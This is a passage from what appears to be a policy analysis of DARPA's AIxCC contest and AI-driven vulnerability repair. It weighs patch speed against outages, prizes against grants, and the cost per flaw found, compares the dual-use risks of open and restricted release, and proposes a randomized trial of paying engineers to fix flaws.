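Organizations have reason to install patches quickly, and they have many more to install than before. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June 2026 update, a record at the time, and 622 in July. In November it fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. CISA now tells US federal agencies to install the most urgent patches within three days.

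Hurried patches can break things. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

The NSA outage has the clearest connection to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up properly after agencies patched flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The NSA blamed scheduled routine maintenance, which could include installing patches. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but didn't say whether the fix was for security.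 For most of the other outages, the evidence that hurried patching was to blame is the opinion of outside experts.

Whether to patch quickly or test first depends heavily on knowing which flaws attackers are using. Suppose a hospital receives patches for 1,000 flaws, and attackers will eventually use 14 of them, roughly VulnCheck's ratio. By VulnCheck's timings, attackers will be using about three of the 14 by the day of publication and another two within a month. Suppose also that one hurried patch in 200 causes an outage, a figure invented for this example.

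If the hospital installs all 1,000 patches immediately, it can expect five outages. If it tests every patch for a month, it may avoid them all, but during that month attackers will be using five flaws that it hasn't repaired. If it installs only the patches for those five flaws immediately and tests the other 995, it has about a 2.5% chance of an outage and is much less exposed to attack. It can't identify all five in advance, but it could install three immediately and the other two as soon as somebody reports an attack. Prompt warnings about attacks, which experts also wanted from the government's clearinghouse, could therefore reduce both break-ins and outages.

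Downtime is a cost of defense, so any estimate of the offense-defense balance should include it. No one has yet published data comparing the cost of downtime and repairs with what attackers spend on the same targets. Attacks on unguarded test networks have clearly become cheap, but the evidence does not show whether the overall balance has moved toward attackers or defenders.

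## Whether the funding caused the change

Even a clear shift toward defenders would not show that the funding caused it. AI models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026 for commercial reasons, and would have done so without DARPA.

### What would have happened anyway

One argument against crediting AIxCC with the change is that language models improved during the contest. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, says in a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast that his team tested every language model service at the start and found none usable. The team did well in the semifinal with older methods. It then repeated a test in which it replaced the names in a piece of code with meaningless words. The team had written the code itself so that no model could have seen it in training. Earlier models couldn't work out what such code did, but those available around the time of the semifinal could. Team Atlanta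 then put a huge effort into designing AI agents.

DARPA hadn't paid for the improvement in AI models that probably explains a good part of the jump from 37% of planted flaws found in the semifinal to 86% in the final.

Private teams also got similar results without prize money. Google's *A summer of security* says that Big Sleep, the company's AI agent for finding unknown flaws, had found its first real one by November 2024. In 2025 Google used Big Sleep and intelligence about attackers to find a critical SQLite flaw known only to attackers, who Google Cloud reports were about to use it. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* covers twenty more flaws, in programs such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick. That number is close to the 25 real flaws that all seven AIxCC systems found in the final.

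Popa and Flynn (2025) presented Google's repair agent, CodeMender, two months after the final. Mandiant, also part of Google, later built a tool that found over 100 serious, verified flaws in two days (Help Net Security, *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*).

Google is not an independent comparison, though, because it supported AIxCC with model credits and its OSS-Fuzz service. Team Atlanta's SQLite flaw was also public by August 2024, when a post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) linked to the details. Google and the AIxCC teams could have drawn on each other's ideas.

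Some finalists had been working on the problem for years. When Trail of Bits (2024) won its first $1 million, it wrote that it had long applied machine learning to security and had competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge. It might well have built something like Buttercup without the funding, but later or on a smaller scale.

### What the contest added

However, the contest drew a lot of work from people who would otherwise have worked on other things. lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, writes in *Two-year Recap* that the team largely abandoned hacking contests, coursework and even research projects. About 15 members worked full-time on the system for the final. Kim says Team Atlanta had no time for publications during the two years. The contest added effort to finding and repairing flaws, but part of it displaced other security research, so the net gain was smaller.

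The money mattered to at least one team. According to Arizona State University's *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition*, the first $1 million funded Shellphish's early work and the next $2 million would let the team continue. But the university was writing about its own staff winning a prize, and the article doesn't explain what they would have done without the money. Kim and lkmidas don't explain this either.

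Kim told Georgia Tech (2025) that the team had started out as AI skeptics, and DARPA officials count winning over such skeptics among the contest's achievements. These people would probably have changed their minds before long anyway as the models improved.

The rules also changed what the teams built. Many members of 42-b3yond-6ug wanted to try something new, but their mentor insisted on stability, because a system that failed on the second or third day could not recover. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams' current systems can test patches because the contest required it.

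The funding's clearest contribution is the public code. Mandiant keeps its tool internal and Theori sells its own, so all seven teams would probably not have given everything away without being paid to. Outsiders have used the code less than anything else the funding produced, because the systems were so hard to run.

The contest also trained people, though not all of them went on to protect infrastructure. Kim says four of his doctoral students formed a company to audit smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain. An audit typically costs $20,000 to $50,000. Samsung, whose engineers were on the team, began using the published system on its projects right after the contest.

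On this evidence, AIxCC probably brought automated repair forward by months rather than years. Google had a repair agent soon afterward, and Claude Code, which was developed independently of the prize, correctly patched 33 of the 63 planted flaws when researchers gave it the crashing inputs.

### Research on prizes and grants

Economists have a well-developed theory of prizes, but *Innovation inducement prizes* acknowledges that they have very little evidence about them. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found only one study showing that prizes offered for future inventions led to more patents. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes, agrees that there is still little evidence on whether they lead to work that would not have happened otherwise.

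*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, examines prizes in England in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Prizes can look effective because organizers choose fields where inventors are already busy. But for part of the period, the society that gave these prizes had to rotate the categories on a strict schedule, so it couldn't favor busy fields. The prizes still attracted more entries and improved the quality of inventions. The society's gold medal worked especially well, which suggests that prestige can matter as much as cash. Kim similarly credits the public attention and head-to-head scoring for his team's effort. DARPA might therefore have got much of the same work for less money.

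People who favor prizes often point to how much competitors spend. Teams invested over $100 million to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. AIxCC probably didn't attract money on that scale, because DARPA paid the finalists along the way. 42-b3yond-6ug had won $3 million before the final, twice what it would cost to employ 15 people for a year at $100,000 each. Competitors' spending is a bargain for the funder but still a cost to society. Challenge Works summarizes a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright in which rival teams duplicate one another's work and keep their findings secret. The AIxCC teams duplicated some work, since each built its own version of the same supporting software.

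The evidence on grants is better. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies small research awards from the US Air Force, which ranks applicants and funds those above a cutoff. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

The Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time. In the open kind, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Winning one raised a company's chance of a later military contract by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of venture capital by 12 points. In the conventional kind, the Air Force specified the product, and winning had no positive effect on either outcome and only made the company more likely to win another award from the same program.

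AIxCC was partly prescriptive and partly open, because DARPA specified the task in great detail but left the method to the teams. The approach of Howell and colleagues' Air Force study could be applied to it by tracking what became of the teams that just missed the final. But only a handful of the 42 teams can have been close to the cutoff, whereas the Air Force study had 2,283 companies. OpenAI's grant program, which received over a thousand applications, would be a somewhat better candidate if OpenAI kept its reviewers' scores.

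### Who benefits from a published tool

Funding can also cause harm. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers could gain an advantage from these tools if they get access to the same data.

DARPA's main safeguard was to reward repair. In Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of the final scores, patches earned 42% of all points before penalties, proofs 29% and bundles 26%. But Kim says that writing an input that triggers a flaw is much harder than locating the flaw, and took his team much more time. Four of the seven systems couldn't write a patch without such an input, so the reward for patches pushed the tools toward defense without removing their offensive ability.

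The difficulty of running the published systems probably held back defenders more than capable attackers. Moving Atlantis's flaw-finding parts to OSS-CRS took about eight days of an engineer's time, which an intelligence agency can easily spare but a volunteer maintainer usually can't.

A better safeguard is that the systems mostly rely on commercial models, so an AI company can cut off a customer it catches misusing them. This may not last, because Kim's group is adding open models for hospitals and government offices, some of which don't allow internet access during security tests. The group is also working on a way to analyze programs without their source code, which hospitals rarely have. Both changes would also help an attacker who lacks the source code and doesn't want a company watching.

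Restricted access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, keeps a strong tool away from unknown users for a while, but it also lets a company decide who counts as a defender. Mythos Preview stood out in April 2026, but by December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test network. The value of a head start of a few months depends on how much defenders repair in that time, and by November projects had patched just 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

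If private tools had already made the AIxCC systems redundant, publishing those systems gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so critics can't easily argue both that the competition added nothing and that it helped attackers. Open release seems right for systems like these, which were never far ahead of what anyone could buy. The case for restriction is much stronger when a model is well ahead of everything else, provided someone pays to fix vulnerabilities while access is restricted.

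### What one flaw cost

Anyone who wants AIxCC to look cheap or expensive can find a suitable figure:

| Money counted | Results counted | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and models in the final, $359,000 | About 2,360 successful tasks | $152 |
| Follow-on prizes, $830,000 | 83 real flaws found | $10,000 |
| Computing and models in the final, $359,000 | 25 real flaws found | $14,400 |
| All prizes, $30.3 million | 108 real flaws found in the final and afterward | $281,000 |
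| Contest prizes, $30.5 million by Woeste's count | 27 issues reproduced | $1.1 million |
| Contest prizes, $29.5 million by DARPA's count | 12 real flaws patched in the final | $2.5 million |

The highest figure is about 16,000 times the lowest, and the arithmetic is correct in every row.

DARPA set the $10,000 price. The agency's director, Stephen Winchell, said on its podcast that it would pay the follow-on prizes $10,000 at a time. The figure therefore doesn't measure what the work cost the teams or what it was worth to anyone else, and it leaves out the cost of building the systems.

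The figure of $1.1 million per real flaw has the opposite fault, because it attributes the contest's whole cost to the real flaws, which were a by-product. DARPA paid mainly for systems that could find and repair planted flaws. The figure also leaves out the public code, the trained people and the flaws the teams found later. Including those later flaws cuts the cost per flaw to about a quarter, and it will keep falling as long as anyone uses the tools.

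A measure of value would have to count the attacks that the program prevented. A rough version for the 83 flaws from the follow-on prizes shows how much is missing. Suppose projects repair 52% of them, the rate for the two teams with full records, and that half of those repairs would not have happened otherwise. Suppose also that two-thirds of users install the patches, and that attackers would have used 1.4% of the flaws, which is VulnCheck's ratio for published flaws in general. The expected number of exploited flaws prevented is then:

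83 × 0.52 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.014 ≈ 0.2

At $830,000, that comes to about $4 million for each exploited flaw prevented. Counting all the prizes and all 108 flaws raises the figure to about $116 million. Equifax paid at least $380 million after intruders used one flaw, so even $116 million could be worth spending if the flaws were in software as exposed as Apache Struts, but $4 million would be wasted if they were in code that attackers ignore. Two of the five numbers are guesses, and cutting the additional share from 50% to 25% would double the cost.

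### Comparing the ways of paying

The main instruments have different records:

| Instrument | What it has changed | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for building a tool | Teams built and published seven working systems | Maintenance: two of the seven were active by May 2026 |
| Prize for real finds | Teams found 83 flaws in software that people use | How many the projects repaired |
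| Open research grants | Air Force winners got more contracts and investment | Whether this carries over to free software |
| Model credits | Partners found flaws far faster | Repair, which didn't keep up |
| Paid engineers who bring patches | Projects repaired 23% to 56% of reported flaws | Whether those projects would have done well anyway |
| Purchasing rule | At least one foreign DNA supplier improved its screening | How well suppliers screen when nobody tests them |

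Only the grants have strong causal evidence, and it comes from another field. The purchasing rule has the next strongest evidence. The German supplier said it improved its screening because of the rule, but that is only one company. Free tools have had much less influence where screening is voluntary.

The case for credits is weakest where models are already affordable. In the AIxCC final, the seven teams together used $82,000 of their $350,000 allowance for models, and five of them used less than a quarter of their share. The winner used 59% of its share, so the allowance may have helped that team, but most of the teams were limited by something other than their model budget.

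According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Trail of Bits planned to spend part of its $3 million prize on maintaining Buttercup. The published prize terms did not require this, so a funder who wants a tool to last should pay for its maintenance separately.

### A trial of paid repair

No one can observe what would have happened from 2023 onward without AIxCC, but a funder could test whether paying for repair works. It could start with 200 open-source projects that want help and have confirmed flaws waiting to be fixed. Researchers would pair projects of similar size, programming language and backlog, then toss a coin to decide which project in each pair gets engineers for six months to write patches and help release them. The other project would get the same vulnerability reports but wait six months for the engineers.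 This would be fair if the funder could afford to help only half of the projects at a time.

The researchers should publish in advance what they will count, so that nobody can choose the most flattering measure later. The main outcome should be the share of confirmed serious flaws fixed in an official release within six months. A patch in the project's code isn't enough, because it may not have been released. In GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached a release. The researchers should also record how many users install the new version, how many hours the maintainers spend and how many patches break something. They should include projects that drop out, because leaving them out would make the help look more effective than it was.

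Two hundred projects should be enough. Suppose projects fix 12% of flaws without help, the rate for Anthropic's scanning, and 23% with it, the rate for Patch the Planet. If flaws were independent, about 180 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But flaws in one project share a maintainer, who may fix all of them or none. With seven or eight flaws per project and a moderate correlation of 0.3 between them, each group would need about 540 flaws, or 72 projects. A hundred projects per group would leave room for dropouts.

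Attacks are too rare to serve as the trial's main outcome. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, detecting even a halving of that rate would take about 1,300 projects per group, but only a little over a thousand projects use OSS-Fuzz.

If each flaw took two person-days and an engineer cost $200,000 a year, the first six months of help would cost about $1.4 million, the amount DARPA set aside for its follow-on prizes.

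If the projects without engineers had fixed just as many flaws after six months, the money would have paid for work that maintainers were going to do anyway. The release dates would show whether it had at least sped up the repairs, which would still help because attackers exploit many flaws within a month of publication. With more projects, the funder could add a third group that received model credits of the same value, to find out whether credits help as much as engineers.
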